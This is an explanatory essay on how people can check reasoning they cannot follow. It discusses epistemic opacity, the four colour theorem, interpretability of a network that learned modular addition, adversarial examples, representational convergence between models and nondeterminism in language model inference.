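# Checking the reasoning of minds that do not think as humans do

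## What is there to check when another mind reasons differently?

A reader normally checks a piece of reasoning by starting from its stated assumptions and following each step to see whether the steps lead to the conclusion. Some people, and by now many machines, reason in ways that others can't check like this, because there are millions of steps or the steps make no sense to anyone else. Philosophers of mathematics and epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) study how far others can still test such conclusions and on what grounds they may accept them. This has also become a practical problem in artificial intelligence research.

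The philosopher Tyler Burge described a small version of this problem, in which a mathematical genius gives explanations so obscure that other mathematicians don't really understand the reasoning behind the results. Duede and Davey (2024) retell the case in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* and note that a strong enough track record would still give people a reason to believe the genius, though a different kind of reason from the one a proof gives. Suppose the record is perfect, so that every theorem of the genius's that others have managed to settle has turned out true. When the genius announces a new theorem, the other mathematicians can look for their own proof, try to follow the genius's proof, study how the genius works, or count past successes. In each case, the checker (the person or program doing the testing) learns something different about the reasoner (the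 mind or system whose conclusion is in question).

An inference is a step from some statements, the premises, to another, the conclusion. An argument sets out one or more inferences in words or symbols, and it is valid if its premises could not all be true while its conclusion was false. A valid argument can still have a false conclusion. For example, "all whales are fish, all fish lay eggs, so all whales lay eggs" is valid, but both premises and the conclusion are false. Much good reasoning is not valid in this sense. When a doctor infers flu from a fever and a cough in January, the premises make the conclusion likely but not certain.

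According to the summary of his view in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, Burge holds that an inference justifies a belief only if the believer also understands why the step preserves truth, or tends to. One might want this requirement because a valid argument can fail to show its reader that the conclusion is true. For example, if a deep theorem about prime numbers follows from the axioms of arithmetic, then the argument that goes from the axioms to the theorem in a single step is valid, but nobody who reads it learns whether the theorem is true.

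### Four things a checker can test

The conclusion is sometimes easy to test on its own. In a case that Duede and Davey discuss, Romera-Paredes and colleagues in 2023 used a language model, a program that produces text, to search for large "cap sets". Each point in the search had eight coordinates, each of them 0, 1 or 2, which makes 6,561 possible points. A cap set is a selection of these points in which no three different points add up to zero in every coordinate, counting 3 and 6 as zero. The largest one known before the search had 496 points. The model wrote small programs, other software scored them and fed earlier ones back to the model, and the search eventually found a cap set of 512 points. A checker can confirm this result without knowing how the search went. For any two points, only one third point would bring the sum to zero, so the checker can take each of the 130,816 pairs and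 see whether that third point is in the set. This check would not prove that 512 is the largest possible size, since no list of points shows that a longer one does not exist.

A checker can also test the argument that the reasoner offers. A contributor to the website AskPhilosophers writes that producing a proof may take genius or luck, but verifying one should take only very simple rational capacities, perhaps applied over and over. If the premises are true and every step holds, the proof is sound whether its author found it through months of calculation or in a dream. The checker can be a program, such as a proof assistant, which tests each step of a proof written in a formal language.

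The process is what happened between the question and the answer, and the argument given may not match it. A committee may turn down an applicant for one reason and give a different reason, even a good one, in its letter. Some computer programs have a process that is easy to describe. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Duede and Davey point out that Appel and Haken could in principle have said at any moment which case the machine had reached and what it was doing there, because it did what they would have done by hand.

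That leaves the reasoner's general reliability. Duede and Davey imagine a mathematician who trains a neural network, a program that adjusts itself to examples, on graphs (dots joined by lines). Some of these graphs can be coloured with four colours and others need more. The network makes no mistakes on graphs outside the training set. The mathematician then runs it on the 1,834 graphs to which, in this account, Appel and Haken had reduced their theorem, and it classes them all as colourable with four colours. The checker has no argument to read and no process that anyone can follow, only the network's record on the test graphs. That record doesn't show whether the 1,834 new graphs are similar enough to the test graphs for the network to be reliable on them.

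Passing one of these tests does not guarantee passing the others. A student can reach the right answer by making two errors that cancel out, and a careful mathematician with an excellent record can publish a proof with a gap in it. Burge's genius passes the test of reliability, and also passes the test of the conclusion whenever somebody else finds a proof or a direct check. Anyone can look at the genius's own argument, but nobody else can follow it.

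### Three ways for reasoning to be foreign

Reasoning can be too long for a person to check. Appel and Haken's proof of the four color theorem has 1,834 cases, which took a computer more than a month to work through, and no one has since produced a proof that a person could check without a computer. A mathematician can understand and check any single step of the proof, but would not have time to check them all.

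Reasoning can also use concepts that the checker lacks. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. Weinberg asks how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in the mountain of tape it would produce. A reader who knew only about molecules would have all the data and still miss both. Humphreys adds that some simulations produce large-scale patterns that scientists need new descriptions for. A reasoner that already had such a description could use it to state a premise, and a person without the concept could not judge whether the premise was true. Humphreys asks in a footnote how far humans could understand such "alien categories", and leaves the question open.

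The reasoning may also take steps that people do not take. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* describes medical programs that arrive at a diagnosis by weighing hundreds or thousands of tiny factors. A doctor can read the input, a patient's record, and the output, "flu", and each calculation in between is ordinary arithmetic. But the factors are not reasons for the diagnosis in the way a fever is, and the team behind the program often cannot give any such reasons.

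A checker needs different help in each case. If a proof is too long, it may be enough to give the work to a machine or divide it among many people. A checker who lacks a concept has to learn it first, and more help with the work does not change that. If a kind of step is unfamiliar, the checker needs a reason to think that such steps lead from true premises to true conclusions, and rereading the step will not provide one. A single system can present all three difficulties at once.

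### Opacity and transparency

The usual term for what such cases share is opacity, and the standard definition is Humphreys's. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. These are roughly the elements that bear on whether its result deserves belief. The process is *essentially* opaque if it is impossible for the person, given their nature, to know them all.

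Opacity is always relative to a person. One mathematician may need a certain line of a proof in order to accept the theorem, while another finds the same line too trivial to mention. In *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, San Pedro explains that a process may therefore be opaque to one person and clear to a colleague, or opaque to a student in October and clear by June. Opacity can also be a matter of degree as well as all-or-nothing. When it is essential, San Pedro argues, study can reduce it only to a minimum set by the person's own capacities.

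Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, sorts cases of opacity by who lacks an explanation. A bank's customer may not know why a computer refused a credit card, although the bank could find out. Müller calls this shallow opacity. The bank could remove it by telling the customer, so it has little to do with the computer reasoning differently from people. In standard or "black box" opacity, the experts do not know either, and in deep opacity they could not find out whatever they did. A more ordinary obstacle is lack of time. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, mention that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone has had time to review the old version fully.

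If opacity alone disqualified a reasoner, it would disqualify people too, because they are partly opaque to themselves. The academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) calls it uncontroversial that people have no access to many of their own brain processes, even where they can track the inputs and outputs.

Humphreys attributes the opacity of simulations to computations so fast and complex that no group of humans could reproduce them. Creel objects that speed is irrelevant, because even a simple sum on a modern computer happens too fast to watch, and anyone can read the record afterwards. Size is an obstacle, though, because reading every step of a large program's run could take longer than a human lifetime. Even someone who read every step might still not see how the steps work together to produce the result.

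Creel therefore splits transparency, the opposite of opacity, into three kinds of knowledge about a process:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rules by which the program turns an input into an output.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries that algorithm out.
- Run transparency is knowledge of one particular run, on actual hardware and with actual data.

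A person can understand a program's algorithm, its code, or how it ran on a particular machine without understanding the other two. Two standard software packages in cosmology, CLASS and CAMB, compute the same known function, but cosmologists were unaware of coding errors until a team compared the results. On balloon-borne telescopes, cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data, and someone who understood both the algorithm and the code perfectly would have trouble detecting this from either. Genetic programming produces programs by mutating and recombining pieces of code. People can read every line of the final program and may still struggle to work out what algorithm it follows.

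### Knowing that, knowing why and being able to explain

A checker who has confirmed a conclusion may not know why it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a person can know that it is raining just by looking, while knowing very little about why. In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Grimm asks what a person gains in moving from knowing that some coffee spilled to understanding why it spilled. According to one prominent view, which goes back at least to Aristotle, the person gains knowledge of the cause.

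Theorems do not have causes in the way that spills do, so knowing why a theorem holds must be something else, which is harder to define. Mathematicians still want to know why. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, writes that people ultimately look to mathematics for understanding, beyond true statements. A check of 1,834 cases can establish the four colour theorem and still leave a reader wondering why the number is four. By testing only the conclusion or the reasoner's reliability, a checker can learn at most that the conclusion is true. Following the argument can also show why, though it does not always.

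The ability to explain is separate from understanding, and like opacity it depends on the other person. Burge's genius may know exactly why a theorem holds but be unable to explain it to anyone. A student, on the other hand, can recite a textbook explanation without understanding it. Creel cites the lack of an explanation as one cause of doctors' distrust of diagnostic devices, which they then leave unused even when the devices reduce error.

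### Neural networks and language models

An artificial neural network passes numbers from an input to an output through layers of many simple units. The perceptron, an early and very simple form, multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and gives 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. With two inputs that can each be 0 or 1, weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, it gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is the logical "and". Lowering the threshold to 0.5 makes it "or". Modern networks stack many layers of more elaborate units, and nobody sets the weights by hand. In the most common kind of training, a procedure measures how far the network's output on an example is from the desired one, changes all the weights slightly to shrink the error, and repeats this a very large number of times.

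Duede and Davey stress that the training is not mysterious; students in a first course often have to program it themselves. The trained network is harder to understand. Anyone with access to its weights can print them out and, in a smaller network at least, trace how each unit responds to a given picture. For Creel, one can therefore in a sense see how the computation runs but still lack functional transparency, because nobody can state the rule the network uses to tell one picture from another. Duede and Davey count such networks as structurally opaque too, because one cannot see how a program carries out an algorithm one does not know. The two accounts differ mostly in where they draw the line between structural and functional opacity, and they agree that one can inspect the weights but not the algorithm.

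A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, one word or piece of a word at a time. Developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys Opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026) applies Humphreys's notion of opacity directly to these models, since neither users nor engineers can survey the steps to an output in real time. Many models write out intermediate working before answering, and this text is called the chain of thought. It often reads like an argument, and a checker can test it as one. That test does not settle whether the chain of thought also describes how the network reached its answer, because the chain of thought is itself an output of the network's calculations.

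Interpretability research tries to describe what happens inside a network in terms people can understand, for example by finding what a group of units responds to and how altering the group changes the output. Other methods try to explain a network's predictions without looking inside it. One of them, LIME, which Creel discusses, examines how the predictions vary for inputs close to the one in question and fits a simple formula to that pattern. The formula can give a doctor a rationale for a diagnosis, but it approximates the network only for cases close to that patient's, and a different patient may need a different formula.

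## How different is the reasoning of today's AI systems from ours?

Nobody can state the algorithm that most trained networks use, but researchers have recovered it for a few small ones. At least one of these solves a simple problem in a way that hardly anyone would. Other studies suggest that different large networks sort the world into similar categories, which may be the same ones people use. The evidence that networks differ from us comes mostly from small networks and image classifiers, while the evidence for similarity comes mostly from comparing large models with each other.

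### Adding numbers by turning a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add modulo 113. Addition modulo p works like a clock with p hours, numbered from 0 to p − 1. On a seven-hour clock, 5 + 4 gives 2, because 9 is one full round plus two hours. A person would add the numbers in the usual way and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more.

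The network was a transformer, the design that today's language models use, but with only one layer. It received the numbers as 113 unrelated symbols, with nothing to show that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. At first it memorised the training pairs and did badly on the others. After around 10,000 passes through the training data it got nearly all the others right too, which memorising could not explain.

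The researchers then recovered the method from the weights. It has three steps:

1. The network turns each input into waves. The number a becomes cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p) for a few whole numbers k, the frequencies. This amounts to marking a on a circle, ka/p of a full turn from the start.
2. It combines the waves for a and b into waves for a + b. It does this with the school identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching one for the sine, which together add the two angles.
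3. It gives every possible answer c a score, which is a weighted sum of the terms cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) over the chosen frequencies. A cosine is never larger than 1, and all these terms equal 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of p, which makes c the right answer.

Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. With k = 1, the number 5 lies 5/7 of the way round the circle and 4 lies 4/7 of the way round. Together they make 9/7 of a turn. Turning back by 2/7, for the candidate c = 2, leaves exactly one full turn, and the cosine of a full turn is 1. With k = 2 or k = 3 the result is two or three full turns, so the cosine is 1 again. The scores for all seven candidates, with equal weights, are:

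| Candidate c | a + b − c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 5 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

A single frequency would give the right answer the highest score, but only narrowly. With p = 113, the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answers more than 0.998. Using several frequencies widens the gap, because a wrong answer that scores well on one scores badly on another. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

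The researchers had good evidence that the network works like this. A sum of cosines at those five frequencies accounts for 95% of the variation in its scores. Removing any one of the five made its predictions clearly worse, and removing everything else made them better. The researchers also replaced 433 of the 512 units in the middle of the network with simple wave formulas, and its accuracy did not change.

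The method is a strange way to add, but it is not hard to understand. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains to philosophers that the network represents numbers as rotations and combines them, and *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls the algorithm "completely understandable". It uses concepts that people have had for centuries, and anyone who knows some trigonometry can prove that it gives the right answer for every pair of numbers.

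Other networks do not always learn the same method. Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the input, and according to *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), networks without it can learn modular addition without trigonometry. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the trigonometric method in an image generator, a very different kind of system. Researchers therefore cannot infer the method from the task alone and have to look inside each kind of network. Nanda and colleagues warn that their analysis took a great deal of manual work on one small network and one task. Researchers have since traced parts of much larger systems, including how a language model adds 36 and 59.

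### Patterns in images that people cannot see

Image classifiers seem to differ from people in their concepts as well as their steps. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes a well-known example in which researchers changed the pixels of a panda photograph too slightly for anyone to see. A network then labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Many at first thought these mistakes were malfunctions that arose because the network had fitted itself to random noise in its training pictures.

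In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed a different explanation. They define a feature as any quantity computed from an image, such as how furry it looks. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after the worst small change an adversary could make to the pixels. A useful but non-robust feature helps classify ordinary images, but a change too small for people to notice can make it indicate the wrong label.

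To find out whether such features exist, they built a training set that looks completely mislabelled. For example, they changed a picture of a dog imperceptibly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did the same for the rest of the pictures, choosing the new labels at random in one version and by a fixed rule in another, such as relabelling every dog as a cat and every cat as a ship. They trained new networks on these pictures alone and tested them on ordinary pictures with the correct labels.

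The new networks did far better than chance. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, so guessing would get about 10% right. Networks trained on the random version got 63.3% right and those trained on the fixed-rule version got 43.7%, compared with 95.3% for normally trained networks. On a restricted version of ImageNet, a larger collection, the figures were 87.9%, 64.4% and 96.6%, in the same order.

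The fixed-rule results show lower accuracy but are better evidence. In the random version, the small changes could have added faint traces of visible features that match the new labels, and a follow-up by Gabriel Goh found that such traces account for a little of the accuracy. In the fixed-rule version, relying on the visible features would lead to wrong answers. A network that learned "dog shapes mean cat" would get ordinary dogs wrong, so it must have learned the correct categories from something else in the pictures.

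Researchers still disagree about what that something is. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features are small parts of things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that if non-robust features were as useful as ordinary ones, networks should also be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use non-robust features from those that are just blind spots of one particular network. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for the second kind, since they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features.

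### Knowledge or artefact?

A hidden pattern that reliably predicts the label may still not be a fact about dogs and cats. Buckner points out that besides signal and noise there are artefacts, patterns that the method of observation produces and that may still be useful for prediction. A lens flare in a photograph shows where the light was coming from, but there was no flare in the scene. When Buckner lived in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest would bring on a migraine aura, a jagged disturbance of vision. Buckner had these auras nowhere else in Germany, so an aura perfectly predicted that Buckner was in the forest, but it was not a feature of the forest.

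Some patterns that people cannot see are real rather than artefacts. Many birds have an extra kind of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people. A biologist who ignored these contrasts might not understand why a mating display works. Buckner connects this to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before some future date and blue after it. Every emerald found so far is both green and grue, yet people expect emeralds to be green after that date too. W. V. Quine answered that evolution gave people a sense of similarity that had worked for their ancestors. Buckner notes that this gives people some reason to trust the categories they find natural, but does not show that other categories would fail.

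Buckner suggests three ways to tell real patterns from artefacts. Researchers could classify the artefacts that networks produce and work out what causes each kind. They could use very different methods on the same data and see whether the same pattern appears. They could also change the pattern and see whether anything else changes with it. For example, if changing a pattern that a network had found in proteins let chemists produce the folded shape they wanted, that would be strong evidence that the pattern was real.

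The image experiments partly pass the second test. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered pictures and found that the designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by another network's adversarial examples. This suggests that different networks pick up the same patterns. All five were neural networks, though, so an artefact common to such networks could have produced the same result.

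### Do large models converge on the same concepts?

If learning about the same world leads every capable learner towards the same concepts, concepts foreign to us should become rarer as AI systems improve. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a claim of this kind about neural networks. A network represents an input as a list of numbers computed from it, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Two networks may use completely different numbers for the same input, so Huh and colleagues compare which items are close together in each network's space. For each item, they find its nearest neighbours in both spaces and calculate the fraction that are the same. A score of 1 means that the neighbours always match, and 0 means that they never overlap.

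Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks represented images more similarly. They also compared language models trained only on text with vision models trained only on images, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The better the language model, the more closely its grouping of the captions matched the vision models' grouping of the pictures. They suggest three causes: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They expect models to converge on a shared statistical model of reality.

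In one of their examples, the distances between colours that a language model learns from text are close to those that people perceive. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the idea to brains. If brains share the common representation too, then larger models, models trained on more tasks and models that handle several kinds of data should all match brain recordings better.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a more general idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis, under which most details of one part of the world make no difference to things far away, and a few summaries contain nearly all the information that does. Very different minds should therefore arrive at the same summaries. The position of each molecule in a glass of water, for example, soon stops mattering to anything outside the glass, but the temperature still matters. A mind that began with Weinberg's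 mountain of tape would then have good reason to form the concept of temperature.

Different minds may be more likely to share some concepts than others. Philosophers call categories that exist independently of human purposes "natural kinds", and *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) gives the chemical elements as an example. It also notes that people 100,000 years ago probably had rich concepts about hunting that nobody now understands. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) suggests that natural kinds may stay stable across minds because of the structure of the world, and cites brain research in which social concepts account for a disproportionate share of the differences between representations. Someone checking the reasoning of an unfamiliar mind could therefore more safely assume that it shares their concept of carbon than their concept of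 rudeness.

### How much agreement the tests find

Huh and colleagues note that their highest score between language and vision models was only 0.16, and they leave open whether the rest is noise or real difference. They also doubt that a picture could express "I believe in the freedom of speech". Two studies from 2026 show more clearly what the models share.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some similarity scores rise with network size even when two networks have nothing in common. Wider networks score higher by chance. Deeper ones have more layers to compare, and researchers usually report only the best match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that captions no longer belonged to their pictures, measured how much similarity remained, and counted only what exceeded it. The correction reduced the correlation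 between the language models' ability and their similarity on CKA, a common measure of overall geometry, from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly matched in which items they placed close together, but not in how far apart they placed them.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even the agreement on neighbours is coarse. The earlier studies used 1,024 pictures, and in such a small collection the ten nearest neighbours of a car may just be the other vehicles. In a collection of 15 million items, the nearest neighbours in a vision model are cars in the same pose, while those in a language model are captions about the same model of car. The agreement score for the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is still thousands of times the chance level. Koepke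 and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but not fine structure. Pairs of models that had both learned from images, or both from text, kept their agreement as the collection grew.

Researchers have not settled whether the representations in AI models are converging. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting for the best match over layers can remove the trend in overall geometry, so overall geometry may still be converging. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as already overwhelming, but says there is no agreement on what the models converge to. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), some of the measured similarity may be spurious correlation.

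Whether models reason alike matters more for checking an argument than whether they represent inputs alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and finds that they are similar mainly in how they process the input, not in how they calculate an answer from it. They are most similar on hard problems, where their reasoning fails. Untrained networks with random weights were more similar (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so a good part of the similarity comes from the models' shared design.

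Even full agreement between networks would not show that they agree with people. Huh and colleagues mention that developers often try to build systems that imitate human reasoning, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Yet the chess program AlphaZero picked up many human concepts early in its training without human examples. Language models have a much more direct reason to resemble people, because they learn from text people wrote and do part of their reasoning in words.

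### Seven proposed fault lines

Text that resembles human reasoning may still come from a very different process. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, divide human judgement into seven stages and set a machine counterpart beside each one:

| Where they differ | Human judgement | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Senses and social cues | Text prompt |
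| Parsing | Making sense of a situation | Cutting text into pieces |
| Experience | Memory, intuition and concepts | Patterns in lists of numbers |
| Motivation | Emotions and goals | Statistical inference through layers |
| Causal reasoning | Reasoning and combining information | Combining the words of the context |
| Metacognition | Monitoring one's own errors and confidence | Forced confidence and invented facts |
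| Value | Judgement that reflects values | Predicting probable text |

In their example, a transcript contains the words "say that again and see what happens". A person in the room would hear a threat, while a model that has only the words may treat the sentence as neutral. They conclude that language models complete patterns and do not form beliefs, and that larger models become more fluent without getting better at telling truth from falsehood. They see a danger that a plausible answer makes readers feel they know something they have not judged for themselves.

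The addition network is a counterexample to the broadest version of this claim. It is also a transformer that learned to predict the next symbol, and most of the sums it gets right were not in its training data. It gives the true answer the highest score because its calculation tracks the sum. This shows that learning to predict symbols can produce a method that works because it is mathematically correct, though it does not show that a language model treats history or medicine in the same way.

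Critics of the seven fault lines reply that some of them are differences of degree. They point out that AI systems can follow procedures for registering uncertainty and withholding judgement, which the fault-line account treats as beyond them. Every finite reasoner has to act on uncertain evidence, and on this view people and machines differ mainly in calibration, or how well their confidence matches their accuracy. A well-calibrated reasoner is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The reply works well for metacognition, where one can measure people and machines on the same scale. It is much weaker for grounding or motivation, because a perfectly calibrated system could still have no body and no goals of its own.

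Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning about plausible text but think the comparison is unfair because it sets a person with colleagues, instruments and institutions against a model on its own. People on their own are often badly calibrated, and they rationalise what they already believe. Much of their reliability comes from written records, repeated experiments and hostile reviewers. Cabitza and Colombo also reject the idea that each human stage has a machine counterpart. The movement of a pen does not correspond to interpreting the legal argument written with it. For a checker, the useful point is that outside checks can make up for a reasoner's internal weaknesses, as they already do for people.

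### Length, concepts and steps in present systems

Of the three ways reasoning can be foreign, excessive length is the most pronounced in today's systems. A large language model does billions of multiplications for each piece of a word it writes, and nobody could follow them all. Researchers had to work hard to understand even the one-layer addition network.

There is real but mixed evidence that AI systems use concepts that people lack. Image classifiers can learn categories from patterns that people cannot see, though some of these patterns may be artefacts or parts of familiar features. Vision and language models share broad categories with each other but differ in the details. The experiments on hidden patterns used image classifiers, so they do not show how often language models rely on concepts that people lack.

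Unfamiliar steps are common inside the networks that researchers have reverse-engineered, but much less common in what language models write. The addition network's method is nothing like school arithmetic. A language model's written reasoning usually follows forms of argument it learned from people, though the network itself may not have taken those steps.

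## Must a person be able to repeat an inference to know its conclusion?

Repeating an inference can mean running the same process again, deriving the conclusion by a separate route, or following the reasoner's steps in one's own mind. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 on paper and then does it again both reruns the process and follows the steps. But a computer can rerun in an hour a large calculation whose steps nobody could read in a lifetime. Each kind of repetition gives a different reason to believe the conclusion.

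### Running the same process again

Rerunning a process tests whether it produces the reported result. This can expose a typing error, a temporary hardware fault or an invented result, but not a mistake in the method, because a program that adds incorrectly will make the same error again.

Language models often fail even this modest test. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. The software normally picks one partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token, so the same question should always get the same answer. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes giving a large model, Qwen3-235B, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature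 zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's place of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Each new token depends on the ones before it, so texts that differ in one place tend to keep differing.

The differences start with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they are added can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. In a language model, a tiny difference of this kind can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ends up with the higher probability.

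The software splits up the additions differently depending on the size of the batch, the group of users' requests that a server handles together, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. Many engineers thought the order varied because processors working in parallel finish at unpredictable times, but when the researchers repeated one of the model's basic calculations on the same data, they got exactly the same result every time. They then rewrote the operations concerned to keep the same order of addition for every batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a test on a smaller model, the new method slowed a job from 26 seconds to 55, or 42 after some improvements.

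The remedy is useful to anyone studying how the model produced a particular answer, because without it they might be studying a slightly different calculation. It does little to show whether the answer is true. Queens is part of New York City, so the texts did not contradict each other where they first differed. If the model had given Chicago as Feynman's birthplace, the repaired software could have repeated that error a thousand times.

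### Reaching the conclusion by another route

An independent derivation is better evidence for a conclusion, because it need not repeat the original mistakes. For the same reason, it shows little about the original reasoning. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) gives a flawed version of Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number. The flawed proof assumes that there is a largest prime, N, multiplies together all the numbers up to N, and adds 1. It then infers that the result is prime because no number from 2 to N divides it. That does not follow. If N is 5, the result is 121, which is not divisible by any number from 2 to 5 but is 11 × 11.

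The theorem is still true, and Euler proved it by a different method. A checker who works through Euler's proof knows that there is no largest prime, but has not learned whether the flawed argument works, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse that argument's method. DeDeo and Duede imagine a theorem with two proofs, one clumsy but accepted and the other elegant but doubtful. A third proof would not settle whether the elegant one works, since mathematicians already knew from the clumsy one that the theorem was true. Similarly, people who confirmed a hundred of an AI system's theorems with their own proofs would learn a lot about how often the system is right, but very little about whether its arguments work.

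### The four colour theorem

Mathematicians have traditionally checked proofs by following the steps in their own minds. This can show both that a theorem is true and why, but people make mistakes. In 1879 the barrister Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four colour theorem that anyone with the training could read from beginning to end. According to Quanta Magazine (2023), mathematicians accepted the incorrect proof for over a decade.

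Kempe's general strategy was sound, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used it too. It assumes that some maps need five colours and considers the smallest of them. The proof needs a list of arrangements of regions such that every map contains at least one. It must then show that the smallest five-colour map could not contain any of these arrangements, which means no such map exists.

A region with exactly three neighbours is an easy example. Suppose the smallest map that needs five colours contains one. If we shrink the region until it disappears, the new map is smaller, so four colours are enough for it. The three neighbours use at most three of those colours, which leaves one for the region when we restore it. The original map therefore needs only four colours, which contradicts the assumption.

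Kempe thought that four cases would be enough to prove the four colour theorem. Appel and Haken needed more than a thousand, which people could not have worked out in practice without a computer, according to Secco and Pereira (2017) in *Proofs Versus Experiments*. The number depends on the version of the proof. Duede and Davey give 1,834 and describe the task more simply as colouring that many graphs. The online collection Celebratio Mathematica gives 1,936, later reduced to 1,476. Calude (2001), in *The Journey of the Four Colour Theorem Through Time*, reports that the computer took about 1,200 hours.

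Allaire proved the theorem again in 1977 with a method that needed less computer time, and in 1996 Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas gave another proof that reduced the number of cases to 633. In the 1980s a student, Ulrich Schmidt, found an error in Appel and Haken's work, which they corrected and showed to be harmless. All the later proofs still relied on computers. Enayat (2026) writes in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* that the cases could be rerun, but no individual could realistically read through them. The theorem therefore had all the support that reruns and separate derivations can provide, and philosophers could ask whether that was enough for a person to know it.

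### "Simon says"

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was not a proof in the traditional sense. He thought that proofs are convincing, surveyable (a person can read through and check them) and formalizable (someone could write them out as purely logical steps from axioms). Appel and Haken's proof was convincing and formalizable, but nobody could survey it.

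Tymoczko compared it to the work of Simon, an imaginary Martian mathematician. Simon has such prestige that other Martians accept his results without seeing the proofs, and their only justification is "Simon says". For Tymoczko, mathematicians who fill a gap in a proof with "by computer" are making the same kind of appeal to authority. They have good evidence that computers work, but it comes from engineering and tests. On Duede and Davey's account of the argument, anyone who believes the theorem must therefore rely on the premise that carefully written programs reliably give true results, which nobody can establish by pure reasoning.

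Tymoczko still counted the four colour theorem as something people know. But mathematical knowledge had traditionally been *a priori*, meaning that its justification does not depend on observation or experiment. He concluded that the theorem was the first mathematical result that people knew empirically.

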